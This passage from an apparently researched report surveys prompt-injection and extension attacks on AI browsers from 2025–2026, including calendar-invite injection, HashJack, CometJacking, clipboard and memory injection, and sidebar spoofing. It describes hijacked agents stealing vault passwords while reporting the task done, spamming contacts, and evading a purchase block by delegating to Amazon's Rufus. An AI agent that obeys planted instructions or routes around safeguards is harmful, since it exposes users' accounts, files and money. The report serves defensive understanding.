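Zenity (2026) called the wider group of attacks PleaseFix. The name refers to ClickFix, a scam that uses a fake error message to trick someone into pasting a harmful command into their computer. In PleaseFix, the attacker manipulates the agent instead of a person.

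Both attacks on Comet began with a calendar invitation. The top looked like an ordinary meeting request, and the attacker's instructions were further down in the description, where few people would look. The user asked Comet to accept the meeting. Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack because the user doesn't have to click on anything suspicious. The term can mislead, since the attack worked only if the user asked Comet to handle the invitation.

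#### Files on the computer

In the attack on local files, the invitation led Comet to the attacker's website, which contained more instructions. Comet then opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents out by loading a web address that included them. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reported that the whole process took less than a minute.

Comet gave its agent access to files that the sandbox denies to websites, and the attacker gained that access by misleading the agent. Those files might include tax records or, on a developer's computer, keys to company systems.

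Comet produced safety warnings during the attack, but only after the data had left the browser. Such warnings may help with an investigation, but they can't protect the file unless the browser checks the request before sending anything.

Perplexity first patched the flaw in January 2026. Zenity then bypassed the patch by writing the file's address in a different form, and Perplexity released a stronger block in February, according to TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, says the company bypassed Perplexity's file restrictions twice. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reported that Perplexity had fixed the flaw by August.

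#### The password vault

Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership in September 2025 that brought the password manager's extension to Comet. When Zenity ran its tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. During that time, anyone using the browser, including the agent, could open the 1Password website without logging in again.

Zenity Labs demonstrated two levels of theft in *PerplexedBrowser*, its article on 1Password. At the lower level, the agent opened the vault, found an entry, revealed the password and sent it to the attacker. It then returned to the calendar and reported that it had finished the task. All of this could happen in Comet's side panel while the user was looking at something else.

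At the higher level, the agent changed the password for the whole 1Password account. It also copied the account's email address and its Secret Key, a code 1Password requires to log in on a new device. The attacker then had the information needed to take over the vault and lock the owner out.

A second login factor, such as a code from the owner's phone, would have stopped the attacker from logging in with these details, but the agent could still have copied individual passwords out of the open vault.

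1Password concluded on 24 November 2025 that its product had no vulnerability. This was right in a narrow sense, because Comet used the vault as its owner could have. The company still added protections, which it announced on 30 January 2026. They let users turn off automatic login to the 1Password website and require the extension to ask before it filled in a password.

On 13 February, Perplexity improved its detection of prompt injection, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from sites of their choice. Zenity Labs considered blocking the strongest of these measures because it works regardless of what the model has read. The attack would have failed if the user had blocked the agent from 1Password's site.

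The companies had found settings that would stop this attack, but users had to turn them on themselves, so few were likely to be protected. The default settings were the most convenient and the least protected, and The Decoder noted in March that they remained exposed.

### Five products at Black Hat

On 5 August 2026, Zenity presented a larger set of attacks at Black Hat in Las Vegas. They covered Comet, Atlas, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Gemini in Chrome, and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reported that the team had found more than 20 flaws across the five products.

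#### Atlas, WhatsApp and Amazon

In one demonstration, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on the social network X. The linked page contained instructions for the agent. Atlas opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, and sent all her contacts a message inviting them to sign up too. The attack could therefore have spread to anyone who gave the same task to a vulnerable agent. It did not exploit a flaw in WhatsApp or break its encryption.

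Atlas had filters against such instructions. The researchers got past them by disguising the instructions and misleading the agent about its situation. The newsletter also helped by making the attacker's request look like part of the user's task.

The team then had Atlas change the delivery address on the user's Amazon account and add a tablet to the basket, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*, the researchers did not have to manipulate Rufus, which responded to what looked like a customer's request.

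Rufus was a second confused deputy. It had permission to buy things for the customer but could not detect that her agent was following someone else's instructions. OpenAI's safeguard stopped Atlas from pressing the button but did not prevent the purchase. A rule against unapproved purchases therefore has to cover every service the agent can delegate to, which is difficult when other companies run those services.

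Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, but accounts of what happened next conflict. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* said in August that the flaws were still unpatched. According to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026), OpenAI said it had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue, and that the new protections also covered browsing in the ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be partly right if the update blocked the reported attack but not similar ones. OpenAI closed Atlas four days after the presentation, so the remaining question is how well those protections work in the app.

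#### Claude, email and one-time passcodes

The attack on Claude in Chrome started with an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Claude to summarise her latest messages, the instructions led it to run the attacker's code inside pages where she was logged in. The code copied her Gmail messages and shared all her Google Drive files with the attacker. The effect was similar to cross-site scripting, but the attack didn't require a flaw in Gmail because the agent supplied the code.

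Zenity also took over the user's accounts on X and the workplace chat service Slack. The attacker requested a login or password reset, waited for the agent to find the verification code in Gmail, and used the code to get in. Brave had exploited the same weakness a year earlier against a Perplexity account. An agent with access to email may expose accounts that can be recovered through that mailbox, even if they aren't open in the browser. A code that appears only on the user's phone would be harder for the agent to obtain.

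Zenity said the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask the user before acting. That weakens the case for relying on user confirmation, although it's unclear from Zenity's short description whether Claude failed to ask or the user approved something that looked harmless.

In one example, OpenAI's own testers had also attacked Atlas through email and got it to send a resignation message. Zenity reported its Claude findings, including an attack that could expose a person's whole mailbox, to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label that companies generally use for reports they don't think require an immediate fix.

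#### Gemini, Copilot and programs on the user's machine

Zenity found that browser agents could reach web pages that programs on a computer make available only to that computer. Developers use such pages to manage databases or run code, and the programs often give access to anyone who can open them.

Through such programs, Comet gave the attacker full control of the computer, and Gemini did the same through a tool for running code. Copilot in Edge corrupted a database. Chrome and Edge both had restrictions meant to keep their agents away from these pages, but the researchers got around them. The results are serious for developers, but they depend on programs that most people don't run.

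The team also planted false entries in the browsing history, an attack on stored data rather than on the page the agent was reading.

The five products are hard to rank on this evidence. SC Media thought that only Gemini in Chrome did well, because the researchers could not get it to interfere with local files and had trouble sending it to a malicious address. The Indian Express reported that the researchers found the most protections in Atlas. The researchers may have meant different things by these remarks, and they did not publish comparable success rates. Despite its good showing, Gemini also gave away control of a computer in one of the attacks.

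Only Google patched every flaw Zenity had reported to it, and it paid the researchers $1,000. According to SC Media, the other companies replied that they could not reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or did not consider them worth fixing. SC Media did not specify which company gave which reply, so Microsoft's position is unclear.

The research won the 2026 Pwnie Award for the best AI security research, according to Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026). The company that did the research has a product to sell, so recognition from other experienced security specialists is some reassurance about the quality of the work, but it isn't evidence of how often the attacks succeed.

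### BioShocking

In June 2026, between Zenity's two announcements, LayerX published an attack it called BioShocking. The company had already published CometJacking, an attack on Comet that used a crafted link. It tested BioShocking on Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Fellou and two smaller products, Genspark and Sigma. All six leaked data, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*.

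The data came from the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. LayerX had put a harmless text file there in place of real login credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* reported that none of the agents recognised the theft as a breach of its rules. LayerX achieved this by misleading the agents about their situation.

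Six out of six is the number of browsers on which LayerX's attack succeeded at least once, not an attack success rate of 100 per cent. A browser would be on the list even if the attack had worked only once in ten attempts. The result does show that the weakness affected agents from several developers, including the two largest AI companies in the group.

LayerX reported the attack to all six developers. OpenAI patched it in Atlas, according to SecurityWeek, but The Next Web said most of the products were still vulnerable when LayerX disclosed the attack publicly.

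### How the cases compare

The table leaves out Opera Neon and the attacks through programs on the user's computer. It gives the date each case became public, sometimes months after the developer learned of it.

| Product and route | Public | The user's request | What the researchers achieved | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Reddit comment | August 2025 | Summarise a page | Takeover of a Perplexity account | Perplexity's fixes proved incomplete |
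| Comet, fake shop | August 2025 | Buy a watch | Card and address details, in some runs | Guardio reported none |
| Comet, phishing email | August 2025 | Handle the inbox | A fake bank login page, presented as genuine | Guardio reported none |
| Comet, fake captcha | August 2025 | Deal with a medical message | Download of a harmless file | Guardio reported none |
| Comet, screenshot | October 2025 | Answer a question about an image | Control of the agent | Brave's timeline lists none |
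| Fellou, visible text | October 2025 | Open a page | Control of the agent | Brave's timeline lists none |
| Comet, calendar invitation | March 2026 | Accept a meeting | Local files | Perplexity blocked access, after bypasses |
| Comet with 1Password, calendar invitation | March 2026 | Accept a meeting | Stored passwords and the 1Password account | Better detection, plus settings the user must turn on |
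| Six products, BioShocking | June 2026 | Complete a task on a web page | Test credentials from GitHub | OpenAI patched Atlas; most others remained vulnerable |
| Atlas, link on X | August 2026 | Sign up for a newsletter | Messages to all WhatsApp contacts | OpenAI said it had deployed an update |
| Claude in Chrome, email | August 2026 | Summarise the inbox | Email, Drive files, Slack and X accounts | Anthropic classified the report as "informative" |

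The requests in the third column are all ordinary. A careful user might have noticed the fake shop or the sender of the phishing email, but no one could expect her to search a calendar invitation for instructions to her browser. In these cases, being careful about which tasks to give the browser matters more than being careful about what to click.

By the end of 2025, the public already knew that a comment on a web page could lead Comet to expose an account. The 2026 cases extended this to local files, a password vault and more products. Some of the difference may reflect researchers' effort, since Zenity spent months on products that Brave had examined more briefly. The newer cases don't show that the browsers had become easier to attack. Zenity had to work around several of Atlas's safeguards to send the WhatsApp messages, whereas Comet in July 2025 had followed instructions in a Reddit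 comment with little resistance.

Perplexity needed several attempts to block its agent's access to local files, but this was an ordinary programming problem with a limited number of cases to cover. Once the agent can't access the files, even persuasive text from an attacker can't make it read them. Work on detecting malicious instructions can't be completed in the same way, but detection is the only kind of fix that lets the agent keep all its intended functions, which may explain why developers keep returning to it.

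## Demonstrations with crafted links, the address bar and stored memory

In October and November 2025, researchers published five attacks that used a link, the address bar, the clipboard or the assistant's memory instead of text on a web page. Developers can train a model to distrust text that arrives as part of a web page, but that training helps less when the attacker's text seems to come from the user, whose requests the model is supposed to follow.

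### CometJacking

Many web services let a link contain a question. For example, the address of a search results page usually includes the search terms, so a friend who opens it sees the same results. Perplexity also let a link start a conversation with its assistant, with the question already filled in. These links carried more risk in Comet because its assistant could also read the user's email, whereas a search engine would probably do no worse than return an odd page of results.

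LayerX turned this feature into an attack called CometJacking, which The Hacker News' *CometJacking* (2025) reported on 4 October 2025. It worked as follows.

1. The attacker creates a link that contains an instruction for the assistant, and sends it by email or puts it on a website.
2. The user clicks the link, and Comet treats the instruction as her own request.
3. A setting in the link makes the assistant look in its memory of her earlier activity instead of searching the web. The assistant can also look in services she has connected, such as Gmail or Google Calendar.
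4. The assistant encodes what it finds, so that Perplexity's checks on outgoing personal data don't recognise it.
5. It sends the result to the attacker's server.

This attack only required the user to open a link, whereas in Brave's Reddit case she had to ask for a summary. LayerX says a web page could also redirect her to such a link without a click.

LayerX tested two such links. One copied the messages in a connected email account and the other took calendar invitations. LayerX also thought a hijacked assistant could send emails or search a company's shared files, but it didn't report testing either.

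According to LayerX, Perplexity kept the user's memory separate from page data, and routine tasks such as summarising a page used only the page data. The crafted link got around this safeguard by opening a new conversation that was allowed to use the memory.

LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". A Perplexity spokesperson later gave a different account in *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025), published on 7 October. The spokesperson said that the report was poorly worded, LayerX had not answered requests for clarification, and Perplexity had since found the flaw itself and patched it. The spokesperson also said that nobody had exploited the flaw, a claim outsiders can't check.

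The two companies disagree about who caused the delay, but Perplexity's handling of HashJack, another link-based attack, makes LayerX's complaint more believable. The HashJack report had received the same "Not Applicable" label eight days earlier, and Perplexity later admitted mishandling it.

### HashJack

A web address can end with a # and some text, called a fragment. The fragment usually tells the browser which part of a page to show, such as the opening hours on a library's website. The browser doesn't send it to the site's server. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025), published by the network security company Cato Networks on 25 November, showed that some AI browsers passed the whole address, including the fragment, to the model.

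An attacker could therefore take a bank's real address, add instructions after the #, and send the link to a customer. The customer would see the bank's page unchanged. If she asked the assistant about the page, the model would receive the attacker's instructions along with her question.

The bank could not detect this from its own records, which would show an ordinary visit. F5, another security company, says the attack also bypasses web firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, because the fragment never leaves the user's browser. Simonovich, whose employer Cato sells network tools, accepts that such tools can't see the instructions. He says only that Cato's products can catch some of the consequences, such as a visit to a phishing site.

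Cato tried six scenarios on demonstration websites. The results depended on what each browser let its assistant do:

| Aim of the hidden instructions | Comet | Copilot in Edge | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give false information, such as invented share news or a changed drug dose | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Show the attacker's phone number or a link to a fake login page | Worked | Worked, but Edge asked for confirmation before opening links | Worked in part; Chrome often turned links into Google searches |
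| Guide the user through installing malware or weakening a device's security | Worked | Worked, with the same confirmation | Worked, with the same change to links |
| Send account data to the attacker | Worked | Not observed | Not observed |

In the test that sent data, the user was looking at a bank page and asked whether she qualified for a loan. Comet added her name, account number, transaction history and contact details to a web address belonging to the attacker and opened it. Copilot and Gemini did not open addresses on their own in these tests, so the user still had to act on their answers.

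Simonovich argues that HashJack is much more likely to succeed than ordinary phishing because people trust the website they are on. That is plausible for a false dose on a drug company's own page, but Cato tested browsers, not people. A HashJack link affects only people who open it, whereas the comment in Brave's Reddit attack can affect anyone who summarises the thread. But HashJack doesn't require a site that publishes strangers' comments.

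The same instructions failed on Atlas and Claude for Chrome. It isn't clear whether these products withheld the fragment from the model or the model ignored it. Withholding the fragment would give lasting protection, whereas a model that ignored one set of instructions might still follow another.

Cato reported the flaw to Perplexity on 30 July and, after failing to reach the company, opened a case with Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports. Bugcrowd closed the case on 19 August, then reopened it after Cato sent more examples. On 10 October Perplexity acknowledged its mistake and the case received a critical rating. Perplexity's final fix came on 18 November, 16 weeks after the first report. Cato told Microsoft about the flaw on 20 August. Microsoft reported a fix on 27 October and said it had also dealt with variants.

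Google reproduced the behaviour but decided on 3 October not to change it, classifying it as intended and low in severity. The problem remained when Cato published. Google's decision is easier to defend for an assistant that only answers questions, although an answer with the wrong drug dose can still be dangerous. By August 2026, when Zenity presented its attacks, Gemini in Chrome also had an agent. If Chrome still passed fragments to the model by then, the low rating would have been much harder to justify. Google could prevent this attack with ordinary code that removes the fragment before the model receives the address.

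### A broken link in the Atlas address bar

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* traced another flaw to Atlas's address bar, which accepted both addresses and commands to the assistant. Chrome will usually search for a mistyped address, but Atlas could give the same text to ChatGPT as a request.

*OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) showed how an attacker could use this. Jordà published the attack for NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI systems, on 24 October 2025, three days after Atlas came out.

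1. The attacker writes a string that looks like a web address but contains a deliberate error and an instruction.
2. The user clicks it or pastes it into the address bar.
3. Atlas fails to read it as an address and passes the whole string to the assistant as the user's request.
4. The agent follows the instruction.

In the demonstration, the agent only opened NeuralTrust's website. Jordà suggested that an attacker could place such a string behind a "Copy link" button and send the user to a fake Google login page, or have the agent delete her spreadsheets from Google Drive. He didn't demonstrate either attack. According to the browser's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before many important actions, which might have prevented the deletion.

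The demonstration shows that Atlas could treat an attacker's text as the user's request. Jordà says such requests may go through fewer safety checks than text from web pages, but he didn't measure this. Even with identical checks, the attack would be harder for the model to detect, because users normally ask to visit websites.

Atlas sometimes mishandled ordinary requests too. In February 2026, OpenAI improved the automatic switch between chat and agent mode and said fewer users should now accidentally send chat messages to the agent. This was a usability problem, but it suggests users couldn't always predict whether their text would get an answer or start an action.

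Jordà recommended that the browser refuse an address it can't parse, and that users explicitly choose between opening a site and asking the assistant. Either change would have stopped his attack without requiring the model to recognise malicious text. The changes would make the browser somewhat less convenient, since one box that handles everything is part of the appeal of an AI browser.

NeuralTrust found and published the flaw on the same day, so OpenAI had no time to fix it first. Jordà reports no reply from the company. OpenAI's release notes up to 10 March 2026 don't list a fix, though developers sometimes make security changes without announcing them. The flaw no longer affected users once Atlas shut down, but the browser in the ChatGPT app would need a separate test.

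### Clipboard injection

An Atlas user might also paste a harmful link that she never copied. On 22 October 2025, the day after Atlas launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator demonstrated this attack on X. Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025) reproduced the post and Pliny's explanation.

Pliny changed a website so that every button on it copied a phishing link to the visitor's clipboard. Many sites use the same function for legitimate "Copy link" buttons. When Atlas's agent clicked one of Pliny's buttons during a task, the phishing link replaced whatever the user had copied. A user who later pasted the link into the address bar would open the attacker's site. Nolan (2025) explained in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that the site could then steal the user's login details, including any one-time codes.

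The attack didn't require the agent to follow any hidden instructions. Pliny thought OpenAI had clearly trained the agent to recognise prompt injection, but the agent never saw the copied text, which was in the site's script. A detector that checks what the model reads would have missed the text for the same reason. The user could still have noticed the unfamiliar address or the fake login page.

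When Nolan asked for comment, OpenAI referred her to a statement in which its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injection as an unsolved problem. On 28 October, six days after Pliny's post, OpenAI gave agent tasks a clipboard separate from the user's. The release notes don't connect this change to the attack, but it blocks the method Pliny described, even if the agent clicks a malicious button. It doesn't protect a user who clicks a malicious "Copy link" button herself, as in Jordà's example.

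### Instructions in ChatGPT's memory

Most attacks on AI browsers need the attacker's text to be present while the assistant is working, but stored memory removes that requirement. Since February 2024, ChatGPT has been able to keep details from one chat for use in later ones, such as a user's name or dietary preferences (The Hacker News, *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, 2025). This memory belongs to the user's ChatGPT account and is separate from Atlas's browser memories.

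In October 2025, LayerX reported that an attacker could add instructions to it through cross-site request forgery.

1. The user is logged in to ChatGPT.
2. She clicks a link to the attacker's page.
3. The page makes her browser send a forged request to ChatGPT, with her login cookie attached.
4. ChatGPT saves the attacker's instructions in her memory.
5. The next time she uses ChatGPT, the model receives those instructions and may follow them.

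She could close the attacker's page immediately after step 3 and still be affected. Because the memory belongs to her account, the instructions would apply on both her home and office computers, and in Chrome as well as Atlas. Clearing her cookies wouldn't remove them. She would have to delete them in ChatGPT's settings, where she might have no reason to look.

LayerX demonstrated the attack on a user who asked ChatGPT to write a program, and ChatGPT added code that would fetch more code from a remote server and run it. LayerX described the flaw as a way to "execute remote code", but in this example the user still had to run the program, so opening a page was not enough to take over the computer. The attack is still a real danger for someone who doesn't check code written by a model. ChatGPT also showed a warning, which LayerX considered easy to miss, and LayerX acknowledged that ChatGPT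 might block other attempts.

This attack has the weakest evidence of the five. LayerX withheld the technical details so that criminals couldn't copy them, which also makes the result hard to confirm. The Hacker News article relied on LayerX's report, and the AI Incident Database reproduces that article, so neither confirms the result independently. Still, request forgery is a familiar type of flaw, and the steps LayerX describes are plausible.

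The connection with Atlas is also weaker than LayerX's presentation suggests. LayerX called this the first vulnerability affecting Atlas, but said it affected ChatGPT users in any browser. It considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas logged them in to ChatGPT by default and blocked few phishing pages in LayerX's own test. OpenAI prevented Atlas's agent from reading or writing ChatGPT memories, but that wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the forged request went to the user's account and the user's ordinary chats then used the result.

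LayerX said it had reported the flaw to OpenAI, but neither its report nor The Hacker News' article includes a reply. The Atlas release notes don't mention a fix, though OpenAI might have made one on ChatGPT's servers, which notes about the browser wouldn't necessarily cover. Closing Atlas would not in itself have removed the flaw or any instructions already saved. Even a fix that blocked new forged requests would leave those instructions in place unless OpenAI or the user deleted them.

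### Text that gains the user's authority

These attacks succeeded because software treated text of uncertain origin as a user's request. Opening a link or pasting text doesn't mean the user has read it, let alone that she wants an agent to obey it. Clipboard injection differs slightly because the agent's click put the attacker's text on the clipboard, and the software then treated that text as the user's when she pasted it.

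All five attacks were public by the end of 2025. The last column shows what is known about their status in late 2026.

| Attack and entry point | What the user must do | Result shown | Developer's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometJacking: instructions in a link to the assistant | Open the link | Theft of email and calendar data | Perplexity first rejected the report | Patched, according to Perplexity |
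| HashJack: text after the # in a genuine address | Open the link and ask the assistant a question | False answers and harmful links; data theft in Comet | Perplexity and Microsoft issued fixes; Google declined | Fixed in Comet and Edge, according to their developers; unresolved in Chrome in November 2025, with no later test found |
| Atlas address bar: a broken link | Click the link or paste it | The agent opened a site chosen by the researchers | No public reply found | Atlas closed; no announced fix |
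| Clipboard injection: a button on a website | Let the agent use the site, then paste | A phishing link on the user's clipboard | OpenAI separated the agent's clipboard | Blocked in Atlas before it closed |
| ChatGPT memory: a forged request | Open a page while logged in, then use ChatGPT | Malicious code in a program ChatGPT wrote | No public reply found | Unknown; not limited to Atlas |

Jordà suggests labelling text by its origin, such as typed by the user or taken from a link. A model might ignore these labels, but the browser's own code could also use them. For example, Comet could have displayed the question from a link and waited for the user to press Enter. This would have interrupted CometJacking before the assistant searched her email and given her a chance to refuse, though she might have approved the question without reading it.

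Source labels are harder to maintain in stored memory. If ChatGPT saves an instruction without recording where it came from, the model may later be unable to distinguish it from a preference the user expressed.

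## Demonstrations with malicious extensions: fake sidebars and cryptocurrency theft

A malicious browser extension can deceive the user directly, whereas text hidden in a web page or link works only if the assistant follows it. SquareX, which sells browser security software, demonstrated such an attack on Comet in October 2025 and called it AI sidebar spoofing. The extension displays a copy of the browser's assistant panel and controls the answers that appear in it. Later demonstrations used extensions to command the real agent.

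### How the copied panel works

SquareX published the attack on 16 October 2025, five days before Atlas came out. It had told Perplexity about the attack but had received no reply by then, according to SC Media's *AI browser risks demonstrated by PoC sidebar spoofing attack*. Comet was the only dedicated AI browser in the original research, but SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns of ‘AI Sidebar Spoofing’ attacks targeting AI browsers* (2025) reported on 23 October that Atlas was also vulnerable in SquareX's early tests.

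The attack runs as follows.

1. The user installs an extension that looks like a password manager or an AI tool. Alternatively, the attacker takes over or buys an extension she already has.
2. When she opens a tab, the extension adds a script to the page, and the script draws a copy of the assistant's panel.
3. She types a question into the copy. The extension sends it to a language model that the attacker has set up.
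4. For most questions, the extension displays the model's answer unchanged.
5. If she asks about one of the attacker's chosen topics, the answer contains a false link or a harmful command.

The extension needs the usual host permission, which lets it read and change pages, and the storage permission, which lets it keep data in the browser. The writing aid Grammarly and many password managers request the same permissions, according to CPO Magazine's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Attack* (2025), which reproduces SquareX's press release. A user or an IT department therefore can't identify the malicious extension from its permissions alone.

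SquareX connected its fake sidebar to Google's Gemini, so it worked as a real assistant and could answer questions that prepared text would not cover. A user might get good answers about recipes and train times for weeks before asking about money. The extension is also hard to catch in a test, because the tester would have to ask about the right topic. SquareX recommends monitoring what extensions do while they run, which is sensible, though SquareX sells a product that does this.

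In this attack, Comet's own model never receives the user's question or the attacker's instructions, so it has nothing to detect or refuse. CyberInsider's *New AI sidebar spoofing attack impacts Comet and Atlas browsers* notes that this makes filters on the model's input irrelevant. SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk* explains that OpenAI's restrictions on the agent in Atlas don't help much either. They don't apply to the user, who can still download files and install extensions.

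A website could also build a fake panel into its own pages without an extension. The panel would work only on the attacker's site, whereas an extension can show it beside the user's bank or webmail.

SquareX's founder, Vivek Ramachandran, said that people "blindly follow" instructions from AI. SquareX didn't test how many users would notice the fake sidebar or question its advice.

### A false Binance login page

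SquareX worked through three scenarios, each starting with an ordinary question. In the first, a user asks how to sell cryptocurrency on Binance, a large exchange where people buy, sell and store it. The fake sidebar gives a detailed answer that includes a link to a close copy of the Binance login page, at an address that misspells the name as "binacee".

She enters her password, which goes to the attacker. Kaspersky says the fake page also asks for a code if her account uses two-factor authentication. The code usually comes from an app on her phone and expires within about a minute. It shows that the person entering it has the phone, but it isn't tied to the site that asked for it. If the attacker enters it on the real Binance site before it expires, Binance treats him as the customer.

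A passkey, a login method that replaces the password, would resist this attack because the browser offers it only on the site the user created it for. A password manager gives a weaker form of the same protection. Kaspersky, which sells one, advises users to be suspicious if theirs doesn't offer to fill in a login form.

### Consent to Gmail and Google Drive

In the second scenario, the user asks for a good file-sharing site, and the panel recommends one that belongs to the attacker. The site invites her to sign in with her Google account. She enters her password on Google's real login page, so checking the address would reassure her, and a passkey would work normally.

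The deception depends on the next page, the OAuth consent screen, where a user can give an outside application access to her account without sharing her password. The attacker's application requests full access to Gmail and Google Drive. If she clicks "Allow", it can read her emails, send emails from her address, and download all her files.

Users expect a file-sharing service to request access to their files, and a user in a hurry may not question why it also requests access to her email. Mailbox access can help the attacker get into other accounts, as in Brave's Reddit attack. SquareX recommends that companies block unapproved applications from requesting such broad access. People with personal accounts have no administrator to do this for them and have to read the consent screen themselves.

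### The last command in the Homebrew guide

The third scenario extends beyond the browser and involves Homebrew, a program that Mac users, mostly developers, use to install other software. People normally install Homebrew by copying a command from its website into the terminal, a window for typing instructions to the computer.

The user asks the panel how to do this and gets a guide that is correct until the last step, where the extension has replaced the installation command with one that opens a reverse shell. A reverse shell connects her computer to the attacker's and lets him run commands on hers. SquareX disguised the command so that she couldn't tell what it did by reading it. Once she runs it, the attacker can copy her files, watch what she does, or install more malware.

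This resembles the ClickFix scam, but the fake panel has an advantage over a fake error message because the user asked for a command and expects to run one. SquareX added that an attacker could leave the real Homebrew command in place and tell the user to install malicious software first, claiming that Homebrew requires it. A user who checked only the Homebrew command would find nothing wrong.

### Why cryptocurrency is an attractive target

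A bank or card company can often stop or refund a fraudulent payment, but Bitcoin and similar networks have no central operator that can do so. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the victim gets the money back only if whoever controls the receiving wallet returns it. An exchange may be able to freeze stolen coins that arrive in an account it manages, but the victim has to report the theft in time, and the thief may never use that exchange.

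A thief could steal a user's cryptocurrency through an AI browser in at least three ways. He could steal her login to an exchange, mislead her browser's agent while she is logged in to one, or install malware that takes the private keys from her wallet. A wallet is a program or device that stores these keys, the secret numbers that authorise transfers. Anyone who copies the keys can transfer the funds without access to her browser or computer.

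| Route | Nearest demonstration | What remained undemonstrated | Public by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen exchange login | SquareX's panel sent the user to a false Binance login page | A transfer out of the account | Yes |
| Agent in a logged-in account | Zenity's attacks on shops, email and a password vault | Any action in an exchange account | Brave's attack on a mailbox was; Zenity's were not |
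| Wallet-stealing malware | SquareX's Homebrew guide gave the attacker control of the computer | The theft of a wallet's keys | Yes |

An attacker with a stolen password and a valid code can log in to the exchange and then has fairly little left to do to take the funds, although the exchange may delay a withdrawal or ask for another code first.

Theft through the browser's agent is less certain. Zenity's researchers got agents to do serious damage in logged-in accounts, and SC Media reported that they made Gemini delete servers rented from Amazon's cloud service. A cryptocurrency exchange account is a plausible target for the same methods. But the exchange might require a code from the user's phone, which the agent normally can't read, and the browser might ask the user to approve the transfer. Nobody appears to have published a test of these protections on an exchange, so the claim that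 a web page can make an AI browser empty a cryptocurrency account was still a reasonable inference in late 2026, not a demonstrated result.

The malware attack depends least on the AI browser. The fake sidebar serves only to let the attacker run programs on the computer. The attacker can then search for wallet files, just as with other malware.

### What the panel adds to a malicious extension

A malicious extension is dangerous in any browser. One that can change every page could alter the links on the real Binance site or copy the password as the user types it. LayerX also showed that extensions can misuse chatbots in an ordinary browser. Gispan's *Top 5 GenAI Tools Vulnerable to Man-in-the-Prompt Attack, Billions Could Be Affected* describes a test extension without special permissions that entered a question on ChatGPT's website, sent the answer to an outside server and then hid what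 it had done. LayerX says that 99 per cent of business users have at least one extension and 53 per cent have more than ten.

SquareX found that sidebar spoofing also worked in Brave, Edge and Firefox, which have assistant panels but aren't dedicated AI browsers. A company that bans Comet but allows these browsers would still be exposed to the attack.

The objection is strong for the Binance scenario, because an attacker whose extension can read the password on the real site gains little by sending the user to a fake one. It is weaker for the Google scenario. An extension can read Gmail while the mailbox is open in the browser, but OAuth consent lets the attacker connect from their own computer, even after the user removes the extension.

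The fake sidebar helps the attacker most in the Homebrew scenario. Browsers don't normally let an extension open the terminal and run commands, but the attacker can use the sidebar to persuade the user to do it. Her question also reveals when she is about to install something, so the attacker can wait until then to show the command. An unexpected pop-up with the same command would probably look much more suspicious.

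A comment in Enterprise Security Tech argued that delegating tasks to an AI sidebar turns a minor risk into a serious one for accounts and devices. This argument fits attacks in which an extension takes control of the browser's real agent, but it fits SquareX's demonstration less well, because the copied panel only gave advice and had no agent behind it.

Browser rules forbid an extension from giving commands to another extension or controlling the more powerful parts of the browser, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. If these rules work, a malicious extension can't use the agent's access to files or its ability to work across sites. Two later sets of findings concern ways around the rules.

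### Comet's built-in extensions

Zenity Labs found that Comet uses its own extensions to carry out the agent's actions. On 19 November 2025, SquareX reported that one of these extensions could also run commands on the user's computer.

SquareX described two extensions built into Comet. Comet Analytics processes browser data and monitors the agent, while Comet Agentic performs the agent's tasks. Neither appeared in the list where users manage extensions, and users couldn't turn them off. Comet Agentic could start programs outside the browser through an interface based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data.

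SquareX researcher Kabilan Sakthivel told SiliconANGLE (2025) that ordinary browsers let extensions communicate with programs on the computer only after someone has registered the connection there and the user has consented. He said Comet had bypassed these safeguards.

Comet's built-in extensions communicated only with pages on Perplexity's own domain, so to use the interface, an attacker had to get code into one of those pages or replace an extension. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* shows the second approach.

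1. The researchers made a malicious extension that Comet mistook for its own Analytics extension, and installed it by hand.
2. The false extension inserted a script into a Perplexity page.
3. That page passed a command to the real Agentic extension.
4. The Agentic extension used the interface to run WannaCry, a well-known piece of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment.

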